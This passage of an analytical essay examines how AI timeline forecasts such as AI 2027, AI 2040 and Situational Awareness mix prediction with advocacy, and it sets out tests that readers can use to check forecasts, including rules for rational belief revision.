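| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 | 9% | 60% |
| Later or never | 40% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly call a scenario "AI 2027" while thinking there was a 74% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of that year. Lifland considered it fair to depict any year between about the 15th and 85th percentiles, provided the authors were open about it. In this example the cumulative probability passes 15% during 2027, so 2027 qualifies, as do 2028, 2029, 2030 and probably several later years. His rule lets a team choose from a wide range of years, and a reader who sees only the chosen year can't tell how wide the range was.

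The median was later than the mode partly because of possible disruptions. In a blog post about the scenario's reception, the AI Futures Project gave the example of a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest, each with a 30% chance of happening. A story made of likely events would leave out all three, but if they are independent, there is about a 66% chance that at least one happens.

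Lifland told Filan about a similar problem. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely events for the next month will never include it, but it has a 63% chance of happening at least once in the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027. Lifland now thinks the team should perhaps have included more surprises, although critics would then have criticized each one as far-fetched. A story made only of likely steps will have too few surprises, and if most surprises cause delays, it will also move too fast.

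The team disclosed from the start, but only in a footnote, that its median was "somewhat longer" than the scenario's date and that the story showed "something like our mode". *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* preserves the original wording. Many readers missed this. One critic who had studied the forecasts closely and written a long response still called 2027 "an insane median estimate". The New York Times column kept Kokotajlo's condition that current trends hold, but its readers could easily have taken early 2027 for a firm date.

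On 22 November 2025, almost eight months after AI 2027 came out, the team added a note to the site's front page "to prevent misunderstandings". The team wrote that none of them knew exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their medians had been somewhat longer. Almost a million people had already visited the site in its first few weeks. Lifland had accepted before the note appeared that the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer at the start or taken the time to move the story to a later year. The note was still vague, because "somewhat longer" covered both Kokotajlo's median, which was one year later, and Lifland's, which was four years later.

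### An error that didn't set the date

The website linked the story to several research supplements, one of which forecast the arrival of superhuman coders. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, published a long critique of this model. One of its two methods extended the trend in the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability, starting from 15 minutes. The forecasters gave about 40% weight to a version in which the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

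4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

which never reaches 45 months, however large *n* is. On this curve, AI can do tasks of any length within 45 months, wherever it starts.

Suppose a superhuman coder must handle tasks of about 250 working hours, close to the month and a half that one of the forecasters assumed. If each doubling of task length takes less time than the last, as the forecast assumes, getting there from 15-minute tasks takes ten doublings, or 29 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds takes about 46 doublings but adds only 15 months. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, those 46 doublings would take 17 years. A Reddit user who ran the team's simulation from 15 nanoseconds found that the median arrival moved to 2035 but the most likely arrival was still 2026. Much of the result that readers might have credited to data came from the assumption that doublings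 get shorter.

The AI Futures Project conceded that it had implemented this curve in a "quick-and-dirty" way. It still thought accelerating growth was a real possibility, but said no one should apply the curve to starting points so far from present AI. It added that its other method, which estimated the gaps between benchmark scores and real work, was less affected and had influenced its thinking more.

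The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and later published a full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. In it, the team disagrees with most of the criticisms and denies that they make the model "bad", but accepts that the model had some outright errors. Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had identified moved the median in the time-horizon method 27 months later, from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's assumptions.

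The programming errors did less damage to the story than they might have, because the story's date didn't come from the model. Kokotajlo and Lifland traced 2027 to Kokotajlo's own median, which predated the model and rested on arguments about training AI for long tasks and a crude early version of the second method. Lifland told Filan that the supplements on timelines mainly explained the team's reasoning. But anyone who saw a story with a mathematical model underneath would naturally, and wrongly, assume that the year came out of the model.

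### Authority and inevitability

AI 2027's front page best supports the charge that the team's presentation gave the forecast unearned authority. It cites "trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI, and previous forecasting successes", lists the authors' credentials, and carries an endorsement from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The critic who had misread the median said it would have been more honest to call the forecast a best guess that used mathematics to combine "arbitrary intuitions". The critic also thought more disclaimers wouldn't have helped, because the document's precise and academic look contradicted them.

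Lifland agreed that the forecasts involved a lot of guesswork and that the supplements needed a stronger warning. He objected to the word "arbitrary" because the team had thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone and had a track record. He had also hesitated to add disclaimers because he feared that some readers would conclude the forecast was useless. This is the same problem Schneider had, since an accurate caveat can still mislead readers who overreact to it. But a forecaster who adjusts caveats for their effect is no longer choosing them for accuracy alone.

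Some of the team's credentials are relevant evidence. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports more than a year before ChatGPT. Readers can check those predictions, whereas the length of a supplement shows only that the team worked hard. The team also offered bets and took one at even odds, for $100, that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2028. That bet makes sense only for someone who thinks this is at least 50% likely. The 2028 deadline fits the team's median forecasts better than the year in the title does. In another bet, Jan Kulveit will pay $800 if the new scenario proves as accurate as the 2021 essay by April 2028, and will receive $100 if it doesn't. That bet makes sense for him only if he is at least about 89% sure that the new scenario will be less accurate.

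Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, had a different objection, which the podcast host Jessica reports in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Huang argued that the specific narrative and the emphasis on credentials made the outcome look "basically inevitable", while the team put its hope that it would not happen in a footnote. She wanted forecasters to show readers where they could intervene, but in this scenario, she said, a committee vote of 6–4 or 4–6 decides between extinction and a flourishing galaxy. A friend of hers who worked in AI safety found the scenario discouraging.

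AI 2027 has two endings, so the team can't have meant that extinction was certain. But Huang is right that only ten fictional people get to choose between them, and a reader who isn't on the committee learns little about what to do. Her objection concerns the scenario's usefulness more than its accuracy. If a small committee really will make the decisions, a forecast that gave ordinary readers more influence would be inaccurate, even if it was more encouraging.

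According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that the team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. He said policy recommendations would come later and would make more sense to people who understood where the world was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to lobbying a few powerful people. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his influence and asked why the team hadn't waited and published the forecast and the recommendations together.

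She had a point about influence. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. One online critic took this as proof that a powerful reader had learned about the race from the story, but not about safety. Another replied that it was remarkable for a vice president to treat a pause as conceivable. We can't tell from the interview which effect was larger. Washington had been competing with China over technology for years before *AI 2027*, and Vance could have given the same answer without reading it. The footnote establishes that the team didn't want a race, but readers could still draw other conclusions from a thriller about one.

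### How the predictions have done

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first nine months of the scenario with what had happened. They estimated in February that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and found most of the descriptive predictions on schedule. By July 2026, a preliminary analysis using more data had raised the estimate to about 75%.

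| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

When the team graded its own predictions, it chose the less flattering method. It averaged over categories, which gave a lower figure in February than the 75% it would have gotten by averaging over individual predictions. The team also reported that its original graph of AI's growing ability to do long coding tasks contained an error, so the grade depends on which curve counts as the forecast. Progress was 66% as fast as on the erroneous curve, but 104% as fast as on a typical curve from the April 2025 model. The 66% figure is a fairer grade for the forecast that readers saw, though the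 104% figure counts in the model's favor.

The headline figure also combines measures that differ in importance. How much AI speeds up AI research matters more to the plot than revenue or data centres, because that speed-up drives everything that happens in 2027. In February it was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of what the speed-up was in early 2025, so their figure for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the story.

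In the scenario, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence between about 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly later on, and their adjusted range was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The team's own expectations moved back and then forward again:

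| When | Forecast | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2024 | Kokotajlo's median is 2027 | AGI |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median is 2028 | AGI |
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo's median is 2029 | Full automation of coding |
| First-quarter update, 2026 | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 | Full automation of coding |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 | Superhuman AI researcher |
| November 2026 | The whole team says "likely" in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |

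The event being forecast changes further down the table. A superhuman AI researcher is a system so good that a company would rather lay off all its human researchers than do without it, even if it could replace those researchers with the best in the world. Building one is harder than automating coding, so the shift since February is larger than the change in years alone suggests.

### The update of 10 November 2026

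*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the last move. METR had found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and thought this was mostly due to AI. From that finding, the team calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario.

The result was very unlikely under the team's model. In August the AI Futures Project had reported slightly shorter timelines and said that better modelling and evidence made it "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later it acknowledged that even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The team listed possible explanations but reached no firm conclusion. It based its new dates partly on several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the superhuman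 researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and partly on the old model, keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. With that filter alone, the model's median was February 2027.

Much of this depends on one measurement. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, and the case for being ahead of the scenario would be much weaker. Lifland and colleagues said the METR report influenced them most. They also warned that the modelling might contain errors because they were publishing quickly, given the urgency, but thought errors were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

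The post's title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", gives no probability and omits the text's condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The text is more cautious, giving a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 and saying only that a superhuman researcher is likely in 2027. "After all" also suggests that 2027 was the original forecast, an impression the team had added a note to correct a year earlier.

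The same post recommends an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. This recommendation explicitly depends on the forecast, since the team writes that a pause is urgent "if" the superhuman researcher is coming in 2027. It also depends on a judgement that companies are not on track to make such a system safe. If governments and companies took the advice, the team would have succeeded as advocates, but the superhuman researcher would not arrive in 2027 and the forecast would go untested.

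### A plan with forecasts inside it

Lifland and three others who wrote *AI 2027* also wrote the later plan, which names six authors, according to a forum thread titled *AI 2040*. This time the team labeled its work at the outset. AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". The team thinks the plan should happen and considers it "plausible enough to aim for". Kokotajlo made the same distinction in an interview later that month, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

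In the AI 2040 plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI development together. They track nearly all advanced chips, move them into data centres that both sides can inspect, and raise the limit on AI capability at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe, before superintelligence arrives in 2040.

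Scott Alexander, who worked on both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in AI 2040, while everyone else behaves as they really would, including by trying to cheat. Much of AI 2040 is therefore a conditional forecast of what would follow if America did what the team recommends. Some of its statements don't depend on the recommendation.

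| Statement in the plan | Kind | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without decisive government action, superintelligence arrives in 2030 | Forecast, on a condition | No action and no superintelligence by the end of 2030 |
| China would accept a fair and verifiable deal | Forecast, on a condition | A serious American offer that China refuses |
| Inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips | Estimate | A trial search that misses many more |
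| A yearly payment to citizens, worth $25,000 in 2033, reaches $1.6 million by 2035 | Forecast inside a recommended policy | Much slower growth under similar conditions |
| The two governments should slow AI down together | Recommendation | A better plan, or reasons to think this one does more harm than good |

The recommendation depends on the forecasts. If ordinary progress would take until 2080 to produce superintelligence, a decade of inspections would be a heavy burden for little benefit. If the hidden 1.5% of chips could train a dangerous system in two years, instead of the ten or more that the team calculates, the deal would not be safe to sign. Readers still need evidence for these claims, even though the plan is labeled as something they shouldn't expect to happen.

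The year in AI 2040's title is the hardest part to classify, because the team neither predicts it nor firmly recommends it as a deadline. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI starts its final rapid improvement in 2040 "just for narrative flow", and if the AI systems of that time advised waiting until 2100, people should wait.

### How far each label travelled

Journalists and critics noticed the new label. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes an Axios report that the group behind the earlier prediction was "out with a new prescription". But by his account, the loudest objection was to the forecast that superintelligence is coming soon. The journalist Timothy Lee found the whole thing so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. This objection is relevant to the plan, since anyone who rejects the forecast of superintelligence in 2030 has good reason to reject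 the plan too.

Others objected that America or China would never agree to the plan. That objection would be decisive against a prediction, but it is weaker against a recommendation. Kokotajlo answered that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good" to an audience that probably won't listen. But the team had also called the plan plausible enough to aim for, so critics could fairly ask how plausible it was. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, said the plan wasn't likely to happen but was worth pushing for.

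Labeling AI 2040 a recommendation also changed how the team could reply to critics. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objected that the plan had no procedure for settling disputes between governments and would restrict AI models that people can run privately. A member of the team answered that they would gladly adopt a better procedure, and that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on such models. Someone defending a forecast can't make such concessions, because disliking a predicted event is no reason to change its probability.

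Even so, the same critic complained of not knowing "what parts of the scenario are predictions and which ones are hopes". In the story, for instance, many countries, including some democracies, join the two powers in overseeing AI. The critic couldn't tell whether the team expected this to follow from the deal or had added it as a welcome extra. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* places the narrative halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. Mowshowitz found that many readers had trouble separating the realistic parts from the hopeful ones.

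Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project had paid to criticise drafts, called the plan an "optimistic forecast". He objected that such a forecast leaves out both implausible and undesirable possibilities, so readers can't tell whether an event is included because the team thinks it likely or because they want it. The plan has AI going from barely trusted in 2039 to running the most sensitive parts of government in 2040. If the team wanted a slower handover but thought it politically impossible, the story wouldn't show it. Ngo also worried that by recommending something faster than almost anyone wants, the team might help make slower options look unrealistic, which could happen even if nobody mistook the recommendation for a prediction.

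Ngo advised the team to remove the dates after the deal. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that this kind of story needs dates and that critics would have mocked one without them. He is probably right about the story, though the title didn't need a date as well. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, pointed readers to a supplement that shows which parts are aspirational and which are realistic. The supplement is far more useful than a single label for the whole document, but few people who hear about the plan will open it.

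The comparison between the two scenarios is imperfect because the second reached an audience that already knew the team and appeared when AI was more advanced. Still, the two labels had different shortcomings. "Prediction" was accurate for *AI 2027*, but it didn't indicate how probable the year in the title was. For that, readers needed a number beside the date, such as "our most likely year, with perhaps a one in five chance". "Recommendation" was accurate for the main argument of *AI 2040*, and at least one prominent headline-length summary kept it, but the label didn't cover the forecasts on which the argument depends. Those forecasts include the team's estimate of 2030, and a reader who took "not a prediction" literally would not have thought to check it.

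## Tests a reader can apply

*AI 2040* has a supplement that separates its hopes from its expectations. Most forecasts don't, so readers have to separate the two themselves. The tests below are in order because later ones use the results of earlier ones. Each will sometimes flag an honest forecaster or miss an advocate, so a failed test is a reason to look more closely at a text.

### 1. Mark each sentence

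Here is an invented paragraph from a think tank, written in 2026:

> In 2025 AI agents finished 40% of the office tasks we gave them, and in 2026 they finished 60%. At that rate they will finish nearly all of them by 2028. Nobody should lose a job to a machine without help. Congress must fund retraining now.

The opening sentence is evidence, because it reports something that someone observed and others could test again. "At that rate" is a model, here the assumption that the past trend will continue in a straight line. The rest of that sentence is a forecast. A value judgment and a request follow. Labeling each part shows where support is missing. The think tank bases its line on two data points, and it doesn't show how the tasks it chose relate to the jobs people might lose.

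Labeling each sentence as evidence, forecast, value or request can mislead a reader. An engineer who writes "we must expect a shortage of electricians" is making a forecast, but a hurried reader would mark "must" as a request. A software company can also publish an advertisement made up entirely of true customer stories, and every sentence in it would count as evidence.

### 2. Restate the forecast so that it can fail

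A forecast needs a date, a probability and a way to settle it. A reader might rewrite the think tank's forecast as: "There is an 80% chance that by 31 December 2028 an AI agent on public sale will finish at least 95% of a fresh set of tasks chosen by the same method." The reader had to supply the 80%, the 95% and "on public sale". When a text leaves that much open, it helps to write down the weakest and strongest claims its wording allows, because the author can later defend the weak one even though the audience acted on the strong one.

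Vague wording may reflect real uncertainty. Wolff and Folli (2024) compare someone's 50% forecast for a coin toss with the same person's 50% forecast for a football match. Only 50% is sensible for the coin, but the person might give a different figure for the match after thinking again. A researcher who is similarly unsure about AGI may describe her beliefs better with "quite possibly this decade" than with "47%", but this test would still flag her.

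Readers can check whether a forecast's precision is justified by changing its inputs slightly, if the forecaster has published them. Suppose a consultant predicts that AI will take over 37.5% of a bank's work by 2029. That would easily pass a test for specificity, but he may have got the figure by multiplying three guesses of 61%, 74% and 83%. If each guess could be off by ten percentage points, the answer could be anywhere from 24% to 55%, so a figure with a decimal place is too precise.

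### 3. Write out the conditions

The think tank states one condition, that the rate continues, but it also assumes that companies will keep paying for better models and that no law will keep agents out of offices. For each condition, a reader should ask how likely it is and who controls it, since a forecast of 70% if a condition holds can drop to 50% once the chance that it fails is included. Sometimes the author is trying to prevent the condition from holding, as in a warning that begins "Unless Congress acts".

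A forecaster who has thought of many ways she could be wrong may list a dozen conditions, which can look like preparing excuses. Her list is more useful if she gives a probability for each condition. A lobbyist can do well on this test by stating a single clear condition that he knows nobody will meet. "If Congress bans all AI research, 300,000 people will lose their jobs" may be true, but it's no reason to oppose a bill that requires safety tests.

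### 4. Accept the forecast and reject the request

A reader can also ask whether a sensible person could believe the forecast and refuse the request. An economist might expect AI agents to do nearly all office tasks by 2028 but prefer cash payments to retraining. Someone who expects this only in 2045 might still want retraining for other reasons. The think tank therefore needs a separate argument that retraining works, and it hasn't given one.

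An engineer who warns that a dam will burst tonight and tells everyone to leave the valley does badly on the test of whether readers can accept a forecast and reject the advice that comes with it. Hardly anyone could believe her and stay, but that is because of the danger, not because she slanted her forecast. A chip maker who forecasts soaring demand and asks for a tax credit passes easily, since readers can believe the forecast and still oppose the credit, yet he may have inflated the forecast to help him get it.

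### 5. Look for what would change the author's mind

A useful answer includes an observation, a date and the size of the revision that would follow. The think tank's straight line implies that agents will finish 80% of the tasks in 2027, so the think tank could have written, "If agents finish less than 70% of the tasks in 2027, we will move our date to 2032 or later."

Advocates can say what would change their minds but choose something that almost certainly won't happen. A promise to reconsider if AI stops improving altogether means little if AI would almost certainly keep improving whether the forecast is right or wrong. Honest forecasters may also be unable to name anything that would soon change their minds. For example, a seismologist who gives the chance of a large earthquake over the next thirty years may not expect any observation in the next five to change that estimate much.

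### 6. Check the revisions

If an author has published several figures on the same question, readers can also check how the figures changed. A coherent forecaster may expect to change her mind, but not in a direction she already knows. If she puts a risk at 40% and is sure that next month's data will take her to 50%, she already has reason to say 50%. Her possible changes have to balance, as they do if she is equally likely to go up to 60% or down to 20%.

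Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this into a measurement. They square each change in the stated probability and add up the squares until the matter is settled. For a coherent forecaster who starts at *p*, the expected total is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 if she starts at 50%. To see why, call her next figure *p*′. Since *p*′ must average out at *p*,

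average of (*p*′ − *p*)² = average of *p*′² − *p*²

If we measure a forecaster's uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability she gives, it falls on average by the square of the change in her forecast. No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so the squared changes must add up, on average, to the uncertainty she started with.

A forecaster who goes from 50% to 40%, 20% and 0% has a total of 0.09. One who goes from 50% to 80%, 40%, 90% and 0% has a total of 1.31, more than five times the expected figure. Even this doesn't prove he is incoherent. Augenblick and Rabin proved only that a coherent forecaster starting at 50% will exceed 2.07 at most 5% of the time. Their simulations suggest that the true 5% cut-off is closer to 1.31.

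The test works better with many questions. Among more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, forecasts moved 20% more than coherence would predict. Thousands of forecasters are unlikely to have all been campaigning for something. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) suggests an honest cause, using experiments and market data to show that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Someone who revises a forecast too little after a major AI result will probably have to keep revising it in the same direction as more results arrive.

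The test can also miss an advocate. Suppose a campaigner starts every new question at 50% and moves to 75% at the first piece of news. Each move adds 0.0625 to the sum of squares and reduces the uncertainty by the same amount, so he passes the test. A reader would catch him only by noticing that he always moves upwards.

The Metaculus median date for AGI, which Sarma and colleagues put at about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, moved by 37 years in about six. That looks like something the forecasters should have seen coming. But a median isn't a probability, and it can move a long way when beliefs barely change. In this invented example, ten points of probability move from the last row to the first:

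| AGI arrives | Earlier belief | Later belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2035 | 40% | 50% |
| 2036–2070 | 10% | 10% |
| After 2070 or never | 50% | 40% |
| Median | 2070 | 2035 |

Augenblick and Rabin similarly prove that any series of expected values, however volatile, could come from a coherent forecaster unless we know how much uncertainty there was at the start.

A fairer test would follow the probability of one fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2033. Suppose forecasters gave this 10% in 2020 and 50% in 2026. A coherent forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a one in five chance of ever reaching 50%. If the chance were higher, her starting figure should have been above 10%. Such a large rise is unusual, but people talk about this series partly because it moved so much. One surprise, such as ChatGPT, can cause several revisions in the same direction, and the volunteers who make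 the forecasts may change too. To show bias, someone would need the same forecasters' probabilities on many separate questions.

A forecast date that keeps moving later doesn't prove that the forecast is advocacy. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, the median is always about six and a half years away. A forecaster who knows this will give a later date every year until AGI arrives, without having made a mistake. The Metaculus median moved earlier, and the *AI 2027* team's dates moved later and then earlier again.

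### 7. Compare the statement with what the author does elsewhere

A reader can compare a published forecast with its author's private messages, bets and investments, which may suggest a different forecast. Jacob Coxon's claim that executives soften their language in public is a reason to check their private messages. But private messages are also written for an audience, and a chief executive may exaggerate to recruits and reassure a nervous board. Differences between messages may also be innocent. Someone whose 50% is a loose estimate, like the one for the football match, could write 40% on Monday and 55% on Friday without hiding anything. Leaked messages may also be unrepresentative, because whoever leaks three emails out of three thousand chooses which three.

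Bets have clear terms, but they can work like loans, as Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky did. In a comment on a forum post about the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but said that anyone who could get a cheaper loan from a bank should do that first. A forecaster may therefore refuse a bet only because she needs the money now or doubts she could enjoy it later. A rich advocate can accept a small bet he expects to lose because he wants the publicity.

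Investments involve larger sums, but they are harder to interpret. An investor who doesn't believe in AGI can still buy AI shares because he expects to sell them for more to people who do. A researcher who believes in AGI may own none because her employer restricts trading. Large American fund managers have to publish many of their shareholdings every quarter, but the lists leave out short sales, which are bets that a share will fall, so they may not show that a fund has hedged its AI shares.

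Companies' financial plans raise similar problems. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that headlines about "AGI by 2027" fitted badly with the $34.5 billion in revenue that Anthropic was then projecting for 2027, given that Microsoft was already earning about $250 billion a year. The question is reasonable, but a laboratory could build AGI in December 2027 and earn almost nothing from it that year, and companies often prefer to give investors figures they can beat.

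### Working through "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, published *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, a 165-page series of essays. He forecast AI that would "outpace many college graduates" by 2025 or 2026 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. He wrote that he had drawn on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

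Most of the evidence for Aschenbrenner's extrapolation is in the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. He counts progress in orders of magnitude, each a tenfold increase. He estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows by half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms add another half. Over the four years from 2023 to 2027, that gives four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000. To reach his headline figure of 100,000, he needs the largest computing cluster he calls "plausible", costing $100 billion or more, instead of the smaller one he calls "very likely".

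The most important part of Aschenbrenner's forecast is the step from computing power to jobs. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and expects another jump of that size to produce something like an expert colleague. The increase in computing power can be measured, at least roughly, but the school levels are an analogy, which he admits is imperfect. He also expects gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and time to think, but says these are hard to put on the same scale.

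Restating the forecast as a probability shows how much his wording varies. He calls it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job, and later writes, "We are on course for AGI by 2027." A reader could take the first as 30% and the second as 70%. If 2028 begins without such a system, he can still defend "strikingly plausible", but "on course" will look wrong.

He states the conditions well. He saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall because developers were running out of internet text to train on. He also expects growth in computing power to slow sharply after the early 2030s, so if the present expansion doesn't produce AGI in five to ten years, "it might be a long way out". This commits him to much later dates if AGI hasn't arrived by 2034.

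The chapter *IV. The Project* is harder to classify as prediction or advocacy. Aschenbrenner forecasts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and says that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". But he also states values and makes a request when he writes repeatedly that "we will need the government", calls the project the only sane option, and concludes that if it is inevitable, "earlier seems better".

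The request for a single government project doesn't follow from the forecast. Someone could expect AGI in 2027 and want courts and regulators to supervise several competing companies, because a single government project would concentrate too much power. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 could want the government to take charge now to improve security. One reader, in a note at BMann Consulting, calls the work "a form of American propaganda" while agreeing that some of it may happen. That reader finds parts of the forecast plausible without wanting them to come true. Even if the project were inevitable, starting sooner wouldn't necessarily be better, since an incompetent project might do less harm if it started late.

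The project forecast is also loosely worded. Aschenbrenner writes that the project needn't be "literal nationalization" and might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing, so ordinary military contracts could almost count. Elsewhere he predicts more specifically that the leading laboratories will merge, that Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars, and that by 2028 at the latest the core researchers will be moving to a secure site. A scorer should use those details. He names no observation that would make him give up the forecast, although he says the timing depends on when officials and scientists agree that AGI is near.

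Several people have graded the forecasts. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a blog post, mostly rates the technical forecasts well and the political ones badly. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), an online ledger, uses AI to help assess forecasts. Their verdicts matter less than the company results and test scores they cite.

| Forecast | Due | What has happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
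| AI will master GPQA, a test of PhD-level science | "The next generation or two" of models | The best score rose from about 60% to 94%; he put human experts at about 80% | Right |
| AI will bring big technology companies over $100 billion a year | 2025/26 | Microsoft's Azure earned over $75 billion in its 2025 financial year; Google Cloud was earning at a rate of over $70 billion by the end of 2025; both figures include much that isn't AI | Not shown |
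| Key AGI breakthroughs will probably leak to China if security stays as it was | June 2026 at the latest | No public evidence by April 2026 that anyone had stolen a leading model for China | Unclear |
| The government will run an AGI project | 2027/28 | No merger of laboratories and no trillions from Congress by May 2026 | Not due |

AI Prophecy Index marks the $100 billion AI revenue forecast as confirmed because Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business together earned more than $270 billion. But cloud revenue includes ordinary storage and computing. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner also describes the $100 billion as a rate that companies "like Google or Microsoft" might plausibly reach by about 2026, so adding up three companies' revenue tests an easier claim. Scoring the forecast fairly requires each company's AI revenue at the end of 2026, which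 the companies may not publish.

The ledger also lists the forecast about college graduates as clearly met, mainly because of exam scores. AI outpaces many graduates in exams, but Aschenbrenner didn't say what else he meant. The forecast about leaks is hard to check because successful spies don't announce what they have taken. A court convicted one insider of stealing trade secrets about AI hardware, but whether those were "key AGI breakthroughs" is a matter of judgement.

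The forum post *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades eight of Aschenbrenner's major predictions. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each grade, so readers can test the grades just as the post tests his predictions.

Some claims can't be scored yet, but readers can check their progress. Aschenbrenner wrote that hundreds of millions of AI chips would be running in America by the end of the decade. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the world's total AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. That total would have to double about every 17 months to reach 200 million by the end of 2030.

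Dubach found in May 2026 that most of Aschenbrenner's political forecasts were unfulfilled or had been reversed. The government had loosened its controls on chip exports, and nothing like a coalition of democracies had formed. The forecasts were close to what Aschenbrenner wanted, which might suggest wishful thinking. But one change of administration could explain several of the misses, and the main deadline hasn't passed. Dubach also overstates what Aschenbrenner predicted by calling it "full nationalisation", which Aschenbrenner explicitly said wasn't necessary.

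Aschenbrenner started his investment fund before the essays had succeeded. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* already called him its founder on 23 June 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched it alongside the essays, after OpenAI fired him that April. The personal website mythos.one says the fund grew from about $225 million to about $5.5 billion, but these figures need checking against the firm's official filings.

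The timing affects how to read some of Aschenbrenner's statements. When he announced the essays, he wrote, "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI." That is a claim about share prices, and also what an AI fund would tell potential investors. In an interview that Dubach quotes, he said that someone could make perhaps 100 times their money if AGI "were priced in tomorrow", a profit that wouldn't require AGI to arrive.

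A reader who has followed the procedure can say what Aschenbrenner claims, which parts depend on an analogy, what he wants the government to do, and which of his forecasts have come due, but not whether he means what he says. He has said that, like Kokotajlo, he refused to sign OpenAI's departure agreement and lost close to a million dollars in shares as a result, which suggests that he wanted to speak freely. His fund gives him a reason to persuade people, but someone who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 might well have started the same fund.

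## Norms for authors who are also actors

A reader can study every sentence of "Situational Awareness" and still not know how far Aschenbrenner's fund influenced what he wrote. Authors in his position could help readers judge this by disclosing what they own, what evidence they left out and what they intend to do. Their obligations to readers depend partly on the role they claim.

### Pielke's four roles

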